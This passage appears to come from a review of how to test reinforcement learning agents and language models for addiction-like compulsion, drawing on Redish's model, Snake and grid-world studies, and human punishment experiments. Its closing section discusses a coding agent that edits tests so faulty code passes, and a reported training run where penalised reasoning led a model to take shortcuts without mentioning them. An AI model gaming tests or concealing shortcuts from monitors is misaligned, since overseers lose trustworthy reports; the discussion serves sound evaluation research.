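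When such an agent is tested with punishment, the floor prevents a penalty in the same step as the drug from lowering the estimate. Even with R at −5, the larger of the two expressions is still D, so the estimate still rises. A penalty for an earlier step, such as approaching the lever, can lower the estimate because D is zero there. In the seeking-taking task, shocks also suppressed rats' seeking more than their taking, though the difference was only one of degree.

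Redish did not believe that any real brain assigns unlimited value to a drug, so he ran a version in which every dose made dopamine 1 per cent less effective. The value estimates stayed finite, and the agent behaved similarly.

### The blocking experiments

Unlike theories in which a drug is just a very good reward, the model predicts that an effect called blocking should fail with drugs. In blocking, a rat first learns that a tone predicts food, and the experimenter then adds a light to the tone. The rat learns little about the light, because the tone already predicts the food and there is no prediction error left to learn from. With a drug that always produces a positive error, learning should never stop, so the rat should learn about the light as well.

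The first test contradicted the prediction: in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus* (2007), Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler found that blocking occurs with cocaine too. Jaffe, Pham and colleagues argued in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders* (2014) that cocaine was the wrong drug for the test. Cocaine slows the removal of dopamine but also inhibits the firing of the neurons that release it, while nicotine increases the short bursts of firing that are supposed to signal the error.

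Researchers fitted 134 rats with catheters and gave them either nicotine or food. For ten days, half the rats in each group received the reward with a first cue, a light or a tone, and the other half received the reward and the cue separately. For the next four days, all the rats received the reward with a second cue. For the half that had received the reward with the first cue, the two cues always came together. The rats could then press a lever to turn on the second cue. A rat that had learned nothing about the second cue should press this lever as often as a lever that did nothing.

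With food, rats for which the first cue already predicted the reward made 59 per cent of their presses on the lever for the second cue, compared with 69 per cent for the other rats, so the first cue had partly blocked learning about the second. With nicotine, the figures were 57 and 55 per cent, which showed no blocking. But neither nicotine group made reliably more than half of its presses on that lever, so these rats may have learned nothing about the second cue, whether or not the first one blocked learning. The overall comparison is therefore a weak test of the model.

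The better evidence comes from the quarter of rats that responded most strongly to the first cue, among those that had learned to associate it with nicotine. Jaffe and colleagues found that these seven rats made 74 per cent of their presses on the lever for the second cue, compared with 50 per cent in the quarter that had responded least. With food, the strongest and weakest responders hardly differed (65 and 66 per cent). Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, takes this as confirmation of his model, which would then describe only the minority of animals that become addicted, while most would learn about drugs normally. He makes the same suggestion about an experiment by Marks and colleagues, in which rats valued a lever less when it began to deliver smaller doses of cocaine, although his model implies that they should have valued it more. The suggestion fits the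 finding that only a minority of rats meet the three criteria for addiction-like behaviour, but seven rats are weak evidence for it.

Another prediction has better support. Because the drug's surge never disappears, a trained animal should show two bursts of dopamine, one at the cue and one at the drug. Aragona and colleagues observed both in 2009, but in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives dopamine.

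In *A Neurocomputational Model for Cocaine Addiction* (2009), Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues object that Redish's agent still learns normally about everything except the drug, whereas people with long cocaine use respond less to other rewards. Brain imaging described in Rutgers' *Amid Cocaine Addiction, the Brain Struggles* supports the objection by showing a weakened error signal in people addicted to cocaine. In Dezfouli and colleagues' revised model, drug use raises the baseline against which the agent measures every reward. This keeps the drug's value finite and restores blocking.

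Redish's model is therefore at best an incomplete account of human addiction. This matters less for calibrating a test on machines, because a programmer who puts the floor into a learning algorithm knows exactly what is wrong with the resulting agent and can adjust the size of the fault by changing D.

### A snake with a drug seed

Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, applied the idea to the safety of artificial agents. They proposed treating wireheading as a psychological disorder and used the video game Snake as a test case. An agent is wireheading when it gets its reward in ways that defeat the system's long-term objective.

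In Snake, the player steers a constantly moving snake around a grid. The snake grows by one cell whenever it eats a seed, and the game ends when the snake hits a wall or itself, so every seed makes the rest of the game harder. The modified version added a "drug" seed. An ordinary seed gave a reward r, while the drug gave k times as much and lengthened the snake by u cells. The agent learned by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each situation.

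Behzadan and colleagues derived a condition under which the agent is bound to prefer the drug. Let V(seed) be the value of the snake's position after eating an ordinary seed, and V(drug) the lower value of its position after the drug. With discount γ, the agent prefers the drug if

kr + γV(drug) > r + γV(seed)

which is the same as

(k − 1)r > γ[V(seed) − V(drug)]

The left side is the extra reward from the drug, and the right side is what the drug costs in future rewards. The cost cannot exceed the value of everything the snake could still eat. On a grid of n by n cells with a snake of starting length L, that is at most n² − L seeds. The drug is therefore certain to win if

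(k − 1)/γ > n² − L

A second condition, k < u, ensures that a snake that fills the grid by eating drugs gets a lower total than one that fills it by eating seeds.

The experiments used an 8 by 8 grid, a starting length of 4 and a discount of 0.9. In the first experiment the drug had no effect (k = u = 0). The second used k = 1.5 and u = 4, and the third used k = 6 and u = 8. Behzadan and colleagues say the third experiment satisfied both conditions, but it does not satisfy the first condition. The left side is 5/0.9, or about 5.6, and it would have to exceed the right side, which is 64 − 4 = 60. That would require k to be greater than 55. The second condition would then require each drug to lengthen the snake by more than 55 cells, on a grid with only 60 free cells at the start. The snake could then eat only one drug per game, so it could not repeat the behaviour within a game.

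The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an agent may still prefer the drug at k = 6. If the snake needs five moves to reach each seed, then with a discount of 0.9 all the seeds it will ever eat are together worth 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁹ + 0.9¹⁴ + …, or about 1.6 seeds now. The drug's reward exceeds an ordinary seed's by five seeds. Eating the drug would therefore maximise the discounted reward on which the agent trained, even if the drug killed the snake at once.

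This exposes a problem in the formal definition of addiction behind the derivation. Behzadan and colleagues describe addiction as pursuing short-term reward against the long-term objective, but their formal definition requires only that the drug leaves the agent in a worse position and is still worth more in total. Every sensible purchase meets both conditions, because the buyer has less money afterwards but is better off overall. The drug in this game is also an ordinary reward, whose estimated value levels off like any other. Behzadan and colleagues present Redish's uncancellable error as their inspiration, but the snake's learning rule does not contain it.

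The results do not show a preference for the drug either. Behzadan and colleagues trained agents 20 times in each experiment, for up to 22,000 iterations, and ran 100 test games. Agents scored highest in the game with the inert drug. In the other two, they ate slightly more drugs than ordinary seeds, but the difference was not significant. An agent that ate whatever was nearest would produce similar figures, since both items appeared at random positions. A simpler explanation than addiction for the lower scores is that a snake that grows by four or eight cells at a time soon runs out of room. Behzadan and colleagues suggest that the agents may have got stuck in a balanced but poor strategy, which more exploration could correct. The study was an early attempt to deliberately induce addiction in an artificial agent, but its agents cannot be used as positive cases.

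### A bonus with an adjustable dose

In a much larger study, *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Prasad (2027) attempted something similar for seven disorders. The agents were trained in small grid worlds with PPO, a standard algorithm that learns a policy alongside a value estimate. Prasad modelled each disorder with a single adjustable term. For depression, moving forward reduces the agent's reward. For impulsivity, the agent discounts future rewards more steeply. For addiction, a drug tile in the corner opposite the goal gives a bonus that does not diminish with repeated visits. Prasad chose one main measure for each disorder before running the experiments. For addiction, it was the share of time the agent spent on the drug tile.

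Without a bonus, agents never stayed on the tile. Averaged over ten agents per dose, the share of time spent on it was 2 per cent with a bonus of 0.01, 0 per cent with 0.02, 50 per cent with 0.05 and 76 per cent with 0.1. At the higher doses, the agents gave up the goal altogether.

Prasad describes this as a graded response, and regards a threshold followed by escalation as typical of computational and animal models of addiction, but the results look more like an abrupt switch. The agent receives the goal's reward only once but collects the tile's bonus for as long as it stays there, so above a certain bonus the tile gives more reward in total. Prasad found the same effect when modelling the repeated checking of obsessive-compulsive disorder. Agents ignored a constant bonus for returning to a checkpoint when it was small, and did nothing else when it was large. Checking increased gradually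 only after Prasad halved the bonus with each return. At the critical dose of 0.05, the drug results also varied widely between agents, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of plus or minus 27 percentage points. Some agents probably settled on the tile while others kept going to the goal. A researcher looking for individual differences like those among rats would do best to start at this dose.

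Prasad repeated the experiment in MiniWorld, a three-dimensional environment in which the agent sees only a small colour image from its own viewpoint. Each episode lasted up to 250 steps. Reaching a green box earned 1 point, and a purple box served as the drug. The agents had a different network and trained for 3 million steps. They spent no time at the purple box with no bonus, but 63, 78 and 74 per cent of their time there with bonuses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, averaged over five agents per dose.

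So the effect does not depend on the grid. The claim that the drug left the agents' movement unchanged in the replication is less secure. In the main text, forward steps stay at around 75 per cent, but in the supplement, which covers three agents per dose, they fall from 73 to 47 per cent at the lowest dose. Prasad also likens the small drop in drug use at the highest dose, from 78 to 74 per cent, to severe human addiction, but with five agents per dose, chance is enough to explain the drop.

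### Removing the bonus

Clinicians distinguish addiction from ordinary enjoyment partly by what happens when people have reason to stop. Prasad tested a version of this by further training the most severely affected agents, either with or without the reward bonus that modelled the disorder, using five agents in each condition. Time on the drug tile fell from most of the episode to zero without the bonus, while agents that still received it spent 68 per cent of their time there.

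The same treatment mostly failed for learned avoidance. In the model of anxiety, the agent loses points whenever a threat is in view. The more valuable goal lies behind a corridor lined with lava, so the agent learns to go to a less valuable one in the open. In the model of post-traumatic stress, one tile on the short route to the goal delivers a shock, and the agent learns to take a long detour. After Prasad removed the penalty or the shock, the agents took the route they had learned to avoid only 20 per cent of the time on average.

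The difference comes from the evidence each agent collects. An agent on the drug tile learns at its next step that the bonus is gone, and its estimate of the tile's value starts to fall. An agent that avoids the corridor never learns that the corridor has become harmless, and it keeps receiving reward from the poorer goal.

Prasad then tried a treatment modelled on exposure therapy, in which patients face what they fear without their usual means of escape. Penalising the safe route worked, but rewarding the agents for reaching the feared route did not, because they never went there and so never received the reward. Prasad reduced the penalty to zero over the course of training and then tested the agents in the original environment. They now chose the feared route 93 per cent of the time in the anxiety model and 90 per cent in the model of post-traumatic stress.

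These results suggest that a test of compulsion should not rely on persistence alone. The agents labelled as addicted stopped as soon as the reward did, while the agents that persisted were avoiding something. Compulsion is not needed to explain their persistence, because they lacked the information that would have changed their behaviour. The addicted agents could stop only because they were still learning. With frozen weights, they would have stayed on the worthless tile, because the reward is not part of their observations.

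Redish's agent would also recover quickly. After 1,000 doses, its estimate in the example above is 3.4. If the lever then delivers nothing, each press reduces the estimate by a tenth, and it falls below 0.1 after 34 presses. Redish acknowledges that this is a poor model of how animals stop responding, because animals often start again later. Therefore, none of these agents can serve as a known positive case for relapse.

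### Whose reward the agents maximise

A sceptic could object to all these programs on the grounds that the designer rewards the agent for sitting on a tile and then calls it an addict for doing so. On this view, the agent is compulsive only by the designer's standard, and it is a success by the standard of its own training reward.

The objection succeeds against Prasad's agents, as a calculation for the three-dimensional version shows. An agent that reaches the purple box after 50 steps and stays there for the remaining 200 collects 20 points at the lowest dose. With Prasad's discount factor of 0.99, those points are worth about 8.7 on arrival. The green box gives 1 point. Even if the agent loses another point by missing it, as the returns in the supplement suggest, the purple box is a much better choice. The agent resembles the one in the maze that loops over a bonus tile and never takes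 the exit. Prasad anticipates part of this objection and presents the dose-response curves only as a check that each term works as intended. His main claims concern effects that he did not write into the reward, such as the difference between addiction and avoidance after treatment. That is a fair defence of his claims, but it does not show that the agents on the drug tile are compulsive.

The objection fails against Redish's agent, because the agent eventually turns down larger rewards for a smaller one and so does worse by its own training reward, whatever the designer intended. The drug's estimate keeps growing, whereas the estimate for any fixed reward on the lever levels off at the size of that reward, as the second and third columns of the table show. The surge D is therefore not equivalent to any fixed amount of extra reward. Redish likewise contrasts his model with the economic theory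 of rational addiction, in which a user knowingly maximises satisfaction over time and does not quit because the loss would outweigh the benefit.

Agents can also lose in this way when their learning rule is intact and there is no surge. In *Addiction beyond pharmacological effects*, Ognibene, Fiore and Gu (2019) placed agents between a healthy reward of 1 and an addictive reward of 10. The larger reward led to a further 14 interconnected states with repeated penalties and unpredictable exits, so choosing it was a mistake on balance. Agents quickly settled on one reward or the other, depending largely on a few chance choices at the start. Simple Q-learning agents that began with the healthy reward reached a stable strategy within 300 steps, while those that began with the addictive one typically took 100,000 steps or more to abandon it.

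Other agents in the study had a limited ability to plan ahead. When agents could make only 50 planning calculations per step, about half were choosing the addictive reward after 1,000 steps, rising to up to 90 per cent after 10,000. With 500 calculations per step, none of the agents that relied entirely on planning were addicted. *Computational models of behavioral addictions* (Kato, Shimomura and colleagues, 2022) reviews further models in which addiction develops without a drug. In one of them, a gambling agent treats its wins and losses as two different situations, so the losses never reduce the value it assigns to the winning situation.

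Ognibene and colleagues chose not to produce the effect by making their agents impatient, because ignoring later penalties is optimal for an agent that gives them little weight, and nothing in that agent corresponds to a person's sense of being unable to stop. Their own agents avoid this problem, but an agent that cannot work out the consequences of its choice resembles an animal that persists under punishment because it never learned what causes the shocks. Such animals are mistaken rather than compulsive, and many of these agents do stop when given enough experience or planning capacity.

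Redish's agent is harder to classify because every choice it makes follows from its estimates of value. If those estimates define how much an agent values a result, then neither this agent nor any other that always acts on its estimates is compulsive. Value can instead be measured by the reward that actually arrives, which a researcher can read from the program. By that measure Redish's agent is compulsive, because it turns down a reward of 3 for a drug that delivers 1. The second measure is better for this purpose because every further dose enlarges the agent's error, whereas further experience corrects an ordinary mistake.

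Even so, Redish's agent has only one judgement, whereas many patients have two that conflict, as when a person wants to stop drinking but continues. Redish concedes that computational models have neglected this conflict, partly because it is hard to study in animals without language. His agent can therefore serve as a positive case of overvaluation that experience does not correct, but not of acting against one's own judgement.

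It is most useful when paired with an agent like Prasad's, which collects an ordinary reward and should test negative. Both agents may spend most of their time on the target reward, so that measure cannot separate them. Instead, the researcher can offer alternative rewards at several points in training and find the smallest one that each agent chooses more often than the target. For an ordinary reward of 1, any alternative above 1 is enough after either 100 or 10,000 rewards. For the drug in the table, the alternative has to exceed about 1.2 after 100 doses and about 26 after 10,000, although each dose gives the same reward throughout.

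## Persistence despite harm

A man who keeps drinking after his doctor has told him that alcohol is damaging his liver meets criterion 9 of the DSM-5 for alcohol use disorder. He may not accept that drinking causes the damage, he may care more about drinking than about his liver, or he may want to stop but be unable to. He is compulsive in the sense used here only in the last case, but counting his drinks would not distinguish it from the other two.

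Shock tests on rats also don't reveal why an animal persists. A rat that keeps pressing the lever may not know that pressing causes the shock, may want the reward enough to accept the shock, or may be compulsive. These explanations are easier to distinguish in people, because researchers can ask them what they believe. Psychologists in Sydney have done this with a computer game, and their procedure needs only a few changes to work on artificial agents.

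### Not knowing what causes the harm

In *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning* (2021), Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues had 135 psychology students play a game called Planets and Pirates. Each click on either of two planets on the screen had a 50 per cent chance of earning 100 points. After six minutes, clicks on one planet also had a 20 per cent chance of bringing a pirate ship, which took a fifth of the player's points. Clicks on the other planet brought a harmless ship just as often. Players could sometimes buy a shield for 50 points. Nobody told them which planet attracted the pirates.

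A click on the dangerous planet earned 50 points on average and lost an average of 4 per cent of the player's total (a 20 per cent chance of losing 20 per cent). The gain and loss are equal at a total of 1,250 points. A player with fewer points had good reason to click on both planets, while a player with more should have kept to the safe one. Shields, and any limit on how often ships could appear, would raise this break-even total somewhat.

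By the last of three rounds with the pirates, 43 players had moved to the safe planet and 92 had not. The 92 disliked the attacks as much as the others did and liked the rewards slightly less, so an excessive appetite for points does not explain their play. They knew which ship was dangerous but had mostly failed to learn which planet brought it. Players' beliefs about which planet caused the attacks predicted their group correctly in 85 per cent of cases, compared with 68 per cent for guessing that everyone persisted. The researchers had already excluded 110 other students who failed attention checks or answered questions too fast or too slowly, so carelessness is not the obvious cause. *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection* (Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Ma and colleagues, 2019) had reached the same conclusion about rats.

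If players persist out of ignorance, an explanation should stop them. *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity* (Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested this in three experiments with 404 students. After three rounds with the pirates, the players read which planet attracted the pirates and saw a diagram of the connection. They had to answer questions about it correctly before they could play one more round. *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2025) repeated the procedure with 267 people in 24 countries.

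| Behaviour of players | 2023 experiments | 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from the attacks to avoid the dangerous planet | 104 (26%) | 70 (26%) |
| Avoided it only after the explanation | 191 (47%) | 126 (47%) |
| Persisted after the explanation | 109 (27%) | 71 (27%) |

In both studies, about 64 per cent of the players who had persisted through three rounds of attacks changed course once they knew the cause. A count of persistent players taken before the explanation would therefore have been nearly three times as high as one taken afterwards.

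Rare punishment made the explanation less effective. In one of the 2023 experiments, each click carried a 10 per cent chance of losing 40 per cent of points for some players, and a 40 per cent chance of losing 10 per cent for others. The average loss was 4 per cent for both groups, but more of the players who faced the rare, severe attacks persisted to the end. Zeng and colleagues found the same. A delay of up to three seconds between the click and the ship made no difference. Drinkers and smokers get evidence similar to that of the players who faced rare attacks, because most single drinks or cigarettes do no noticeable harm.

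Both studies call the players who persisted to the end "compulsive", although Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues say they use the word only for the behaviour, without implying a cause. The label does not fit the definition of compulsion used here, because these players thought they were playing well. When Zeng and colleagues asked after each round what division of clicks would have earned the most points, the persistent players described roughly what they had just done. Although they had passed the quiz, they still blamed the safe planet for some of the attacks, and where their beliefs did improve, their strategy hardly improved. Of the 128 people who played again six months later, most fell into the same group as before. Their scores on an alcohol questionnaire did not help to predict the group.

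Playing a game for points and a small prize is very different from using alcohol or heroin, and none of these experiments recruited patients. They do show that persistence after a warning, even one that the subject can repeat correctly, is weak evidence of compulsion. *Reply to Jarvis and Chong* (Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and McNally, 2023) discusses a reinforcement learning model by two other researchers that reproduces all three groups of players, and the effect of rare punishment, by varying a single quantity. So if a minority of artificial agents persist under a penalty, the cause may be an ordinary difference in a setting rather than a separate fault that should be called compulsion.

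### Wanting the reward more than avoiding the harm

Hogarth (2020), in *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*, argues that people with addictions keep using a drug mainly because they value it highly, especially when they feel bad. On this view, an animal that accepts shocks for cocaine does so because it values cocaine more than other animals do. It should also work harder for the drug without shocks, or choose it over food more often.

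Hogarth found 15 animal studies that measured both resistance to shock and how much the animals valued the drug. In 11 of them, the animals that were more resistant to shock also valued the drug more. In the other four, the two measures were unrelated, as compulsion theory predicts. Hogarth takes this as evidence that high value explains most of what researchers have called compulsive drug seeking.

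The count of 11 studies to four overstates the evidence for an association, because five of the 11 sorted their rats with the three-criteria procedure. This procedure gives a rat one point for a high breakpoint and another for resisting shock, so rats that meet all three criteria will score higher on both measures than rats that meet none, even if the two measures are unrelated in rats generally. Without these five studies, the count is six to four. The procedure does not create the whole association, since more rats meet all three criteria than would be expected by chance. But the association is also compatible with compulsion, because an animal may want a drug very much and be unable to stop taking it. Hogarth also suggests that some of the four studies that found no association may have used measures of value that were too crude to detect one.

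Research on people supports Hogarth more directly. In one experiment, 127 student drinkers chose repeatedly between points for alcohol and points for food. Those with more symptoms of alcohol use disorder chose alcohol more often. When the researchers offered more food points or delayed the alcohol points, these students reduced their alcohol choices about as much as the others did. They seemed to weigh the drawbacks normally but to value alcohol more to begin with.

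How much a person values a drug can change with mood. In one experiment, smokers smoked until they had had enough, then chose between points for tobacco and points for food. After a procedure that improved their mood, they chose tobacco less often than before, as expected after smoking. Those whose mood the experimenters managed to worsen chose it more often. Hogarth concludes that addiction is harmful because misery temporarily raises the drug's value enough to outweigh work, family and the wish to quit. If this is right, researchers who compare a subject's persistence with how much it values the reward have to measure both in the same state. For an artificial agent, this means the same stage of training and the same kind of input.

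### Habit and outcome devaluation

Everitt and Robbins developed the main rival theory, which distinguishes goal-directed behaviour from habit. A goal-directed act depends on the result the subject expects and how much the subject values that result at the moment. A habit is a response that a familiar situation triggers directly, without any expectation of the result. *Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling?* describes habits as fast and undemanding, which suits them to routine tasks, but rigid when circumstances change. According to the theory, drug seeking begins as goal-directed behaviour and turns into habit with repetition. In some users it then becomes compulsion, a habit that bad experiences no longer weaken.

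Outcome devaluation is the standard test for telling habit from goal-directed behaviour. Researchers train a rat to press a lever for food. They then take the rat away from the lever and make the food worthless to it, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with a drug that makes the rat sick. When they return the rat to the lever, pressing no longer delivers food. If the rat presses less than before, its behaviour is goal-directed, because it has combined its knowledge of what the lever does with the new value of the food. A rat that presses as much as before is acting from habit. Researchers withhold the food during the test because a rat that received it could learn to stop pressing, even if its pressing had been purely habitual.

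In four studies that Hogarth considers the best evidence for habit theory, rats cut back on seeking food after devaluation but went on seeking a drug. The habit was fragile, though, because the rats pressed the lever less as soon as it delivered the devalued drug again. Habits also seldom appear when rats can choose between two levers with different rewards, which is closer to the situation of a human drug user. Of 11 devaluation tests on people who smoked, drank or used other drugs, eight gave no support to habit theory. In the other three, heavier users or people with addictions did respond less to devaluation, but they also knew less about the correct response to each signal, so ignorance of the task may again explain the result.

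Defenders of the theory have replied mostly to critics other than Hogarth. In *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction*, Ersche (2024) responds to *Does compulsion explain addiction?* by Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues (2024), who argue that a definition of compulsion based on animal experiments doesn't capture what clinicians see in patients. She mentions Hogarth's review only in passing, objecting that it compares studies qualitatively instead of pooling their results in a meta-analysis. The objection is fair, because the tally of 11 to 4 gives a small study as much weight as a large one.

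Ersche mainly argues that habit alone was never supposed to produce compulsion. Most people can break their habits. The exceptions are the 15 to 20 per cent of drug users who become addicted, who have weakened inhibitory control in the front of the brain. They keep using the drug in response to reminders of it, despite good intentions and full awareness of the harm. Ersche also allows that habit may not be the only route to compulsion, since people with poor inhibitory control could lose control of goal-directed behaviour too. Lüscher and colleagues, who include Everitt and Robbins, likewise present two models of compulsion, one based on habit and one in which the brain overestimates the value of the drug relative to the punishment. The two sides are therefore closer than their titles suggest, but they still disagree about how many patients each explanation covers.

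Jones, Paladino and colleagues (2023), in *Punishment resistance for cocaine is associated with inflexible habits in rats*, tested the same rats for habit and for persistence under punishment. They trained 54 rats on the seeking-taking task, then added a shock to a third of the trials for four days. Before and after this period, they tested for habit by giving the rats cocaine just before the test to devalue it. Rats that sought cocaine from habit before the shocks were no more likely than the others to keep seeking cocaine despite them. After the shocks, the more a rat had persisted under punishment, the less devaluation tended to reduce its seeking. The correlation was 0.43 in females and a statistically unreliable 0.35 in males. Some rats that persisted under punishment were still goal-directed.

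Jones and colleagues interpret this as a failure to switch. The shocks led sensitive rats to attend to outcomes again, while most resistant rats continued to act from habit. The same pattern appeared in rats that worked for food, so it is not specific to drugs. This matters for test design because a subject can fail an outcome devaluation test without being compulsive, or pass it and still persist under punishment.

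### Applying the tests to an agent

The human and animal experiments suggest four checks on an agent that keeps pursuing its target reward despite a penalty: whether it has learned that its pursuit leads to the penalty, whether the harm outweighs the benefit, whether it behaves the same way towards another reward of equal value, and whether it stops when the reward becomes worthless. Suppose that, in the maze with the bonus tile, each visit to the tile earns 1 point and carries a 20 per cent chance of a penalty. The agent can avoid the tile without losing points, and for now there is nothing else to gain.

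An agent that learns only from experience must receive a penalty enough times to learn to avoid it. If the penalty comes on 20 per cent of visits, about one agent in nine will not receive it in ten visits (0.8¹⁰ is 0.107). If it comes on 2 per cent of visits, about four in five will not, however severe it is. Researchers should therefore count the penalties each agent has received before calling any of them persistent. They can also attach the same penalty to an action that earns little. If the agent avoids that action, it can at least learn from penalties of this kind.

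What counts as knowing the contingency depends on how the agent works. The students in the planet game had separate beliefs about which planet brought the pirates and how bad an attack was. A planning agent similarly predicts where an action leads and then looks up what the result is worth. The simplest agents store only an estimated value for each action. If that value is too high, nothing in the agent distinguishes ignorance of the penalty from underrating it, so ignorance and high value are not separate explanations.

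Varying the size of the penalty then shows whether persistence is reasonable. The penalty comes on a fifth of visits, so the average harm per visit is a fifth of the penalty.

| Penalty | Expected harm per visit | Average result of 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 20 points gained |
| 5 | 1.0 | No gain or loss |
| 6 | 1.2 | 20 points lost |

With a penalty of 4 points, the agent receives about 20 penalties in 100 visits to the tile. Persisting is still the best policy, because each visit earns 1 point and loses an average of 0.8 to penalties, for a net gain of 0.2. The break-even penalty is 5 points, so persistence needs a different explanation only when the penalty is higher than that.

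Other features of the maze change when the agent should stop visiting the tile. If it can earn 0.5 points elsewhere in the time a visit takes, it should leave once the expected harm exceeds 0.5 points. Delaying the harm has the opposite effect. With a discount factor of 0.9, a guaranteed loss of 2 points that arrives ten steps after the visit counts for only 0.7 points, so the agent should keep visiting even though the loss is twice the reward. With a factor of 0.99, the same loss counts for 1.8 points, and the agent should stop.

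Many agents also choose partly at random to keep exploring, so they sometimes visit a tile that loses points. A second tile with the same training history, reward and penalty shows how much persistence to expect from this randomness. If the agent visits both tiles equally often, it has a general tendency to persist, or a general error in how it learns from penalties, rather than a compulsion for one reward.

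Redish's addicted agent is a known positive case for this comparison. With an expected harm of 1.2, its estimate for an ordinary reward of 1 falls towards −0.2, and it stops choosing that lever. Its estimate for a drug with the same reward and harm keeps rising because of the floor in its learning rule. Prasad's agents, which collect an ordinary bonus, should leave the drug tile once the harm makes it worse than the goal.

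Outcome devaluation comes last because its result depends heavily on the agent's design. Suppose the tile's reward drops to zero and the agent gets this information without visiting the tile. A planning agent can combine the new reward with its knowledge of the route, so it stops going there at once. An agent that stores only a value for each action still has the old values, so it walks to the tile as before. By animal researchers' definition, every such agent acts from habit from the start of training. We therefore learn little when such an agent fails the test, but a planning agent that fails has a fault worth investigating.

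### When the weights cannot change

All these checks assume that the agent can respond to the harm. A frozen agent that never observes its reward cannot, so the test cannot distinguish a compulsive agent from a non-compulsive one. Devaluation tests have the same problem whenever the agent does not observe the reward's new value.

One solution is to put the harm into the agent's input and measure how much its behaviour changes. The designer could display the current penalty beside each tile and train the agent on many mazes with different penalties, so that it learns what the display means. In the test, the designer freezes the weights and raises the displayed penalty. The agent should leave the tile near the break-even point. If it does so for one tile but ignores the same display beside an equally valuable tile that holds the target reward, it can use the information but does not use it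 for that reward. This is close to the clinical idea of continuing despite knowing about the harm. An agent with memory can be tested in a similar way without a display, provided that its observations include each loss.

The other solution is to let the agent learn again and count how much retraining it takes to stop the behaviour. Take a simple agent that has settled on an estimate of 1 for the tile and corrects its estimate by a tenth of the error at each visit. If every visit now costs 1.2 points, its estimate after n visits is

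V = −0.2 + 1.2 × 0.9ⁿ

The estimated value falls below zero at the 18th visit, after which an agent that always follows its estimates stays away. If the agent loses 2 points on every visit, this takes only seven visits. With either penalty, Redish's agent would keep visiting a drug tile as long as the drug produced its surge, so the number of visits can distinguish a fault in learning from an ordinary reward.

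The number of retraining steps is hard to interpret without a comparison, because practice alone can make an action slow to unlearn. In a common training method, the learning signal for a choice between two actions is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the agent picks the first action. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99, about 25 times smaller. An agent that almost always visits the tile will therefore change much more slowly at first than an undecided one given the same penalty. The comparison tile needs to have the same starting probability of a visit as well as the same reward. Only retraining beyond what the comparison tile requires would count as evidence of compulsion.

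### Language models under prohibition

With language models, a researcher can state the harm in words. For example, one coding agent edits test files to make faulty software pass. Its developers could instruct it not to change the tests and tell it that any run in which it does will score zero. If the agent kept reward hacking under this rule, its behaviour would closely resemble criterion 9, because the knowledge of the harm would be in its context.

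Breaking the rule would still have more than one explanation. In a long session, the rule may be many pages back by the time the model changes the file, and the model may fail to connect a general rule with the particular edit. Asking it to repeat the rule is not enough to check this, since the persistent players in the planet game had passed a quiz on what attracted the pirates. A better check is to place the rule directly before the step where the model has a reason to change the file, and to see whether the model obeys a rule with the same wording about a file it has no reason to change.

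The stated penalty raises a further difficulty because the model receives no reward in ordinary use, so "this run will score zero" is only text in its context. In training, passing the tests may have earned reward thousands of times, while warnings like this one may never have had any consequence. A model that ignored the warning would then be following its experience, as players did when rare attacks had taught them little and an explanation came late. The developers can state a larger penalty and see whether the model makes the edits less often, which would show that its behaviour is sensitive to the size of the penalty. They cannot calculate the point at which it ought to stop, because nobody knows how to compare the value of a passed test to the model with that of a zero.

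Devaluation translates better, since the developers can make the edits worthless by restoring the original tests before scoring, and can tell the model so. If the model keeps editing the tests but leaves alone other files under the same prohibition, the value of a passing score no longer explains the edits. The model might not treat the developers' statement as true, but showing it the score from an earlier run in which an edit earned nothing would make this less likely.

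Developers can also retrain a language model with penalties, but they have to watch what they penalise. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. The decline in admissions did not mean that the model took fewer shortcuts. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

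This is poor evidence of compulsion, although it resembles the behaviour of a patient who answers the doctor's questions about drinking more carefully but drinks much as before. Training penalised mentioning a shortcut, and mentions became rarer, so it changed the behaviour it punished. Unmentioned shortcuts escaped the penalty and could still earn reward. In the planet game, the equivalent player learns which planet attracts the pirates and clicks on the other.

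The result matters more for how researchers measure persistence. Counting shortcuts from the model's reasoning would have made the treatment look successful, so researchers need to count them from the model's actions, such as the files it changed and the commands it ran. The check on knowledge needs the same caution. Once training has penalised a model for writing about shortcuts, its failure to mention a rule or a harm no longer shows that it didn't take that rule or harm into account.

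Persistence despite harm has a clear analogue in reinforcement learning agents that can observe the harm or keep learning from it. Researchers can establish that such an agent responds to the same kind of harm elsewhere, calculate the break-even point, and match the target with a reward of equal value, all more precisely than they can with rats. The test does not apply to a frozen agent with no information about the harm. For language models the analogue is partial. They can receive an explicit warning, which brings them closer to the clinical criterion than a maze agent, but there is no known way to convert the harm in the warning and the reward they pursue to a common scale. Persistence can show that a warning failed to stop a model, and devaluation can show that the stated reward does not explain why, but neither shows how much harm should have made the model stop.

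## Loss of control: doing more than intended, chasing losses and acting against one's own judgement

The DSM-5 criteria for alcohol use disorder include drinking more than intended (criterion 1), as when someone goes out for two beers and regularly drinks eight, and repeatedly failing to cut down (criterion 2). Gambling disorder has a similar criterion for failed attempts to stop, and another for chasing losses, which often leads gamblers to keep playing after they have decided to go home. All four criteria concern a gap between what people do and what they meant to do. Testing a machine for this gap first requires finding something that can count as the machine's intention.

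### Obtaining an intention

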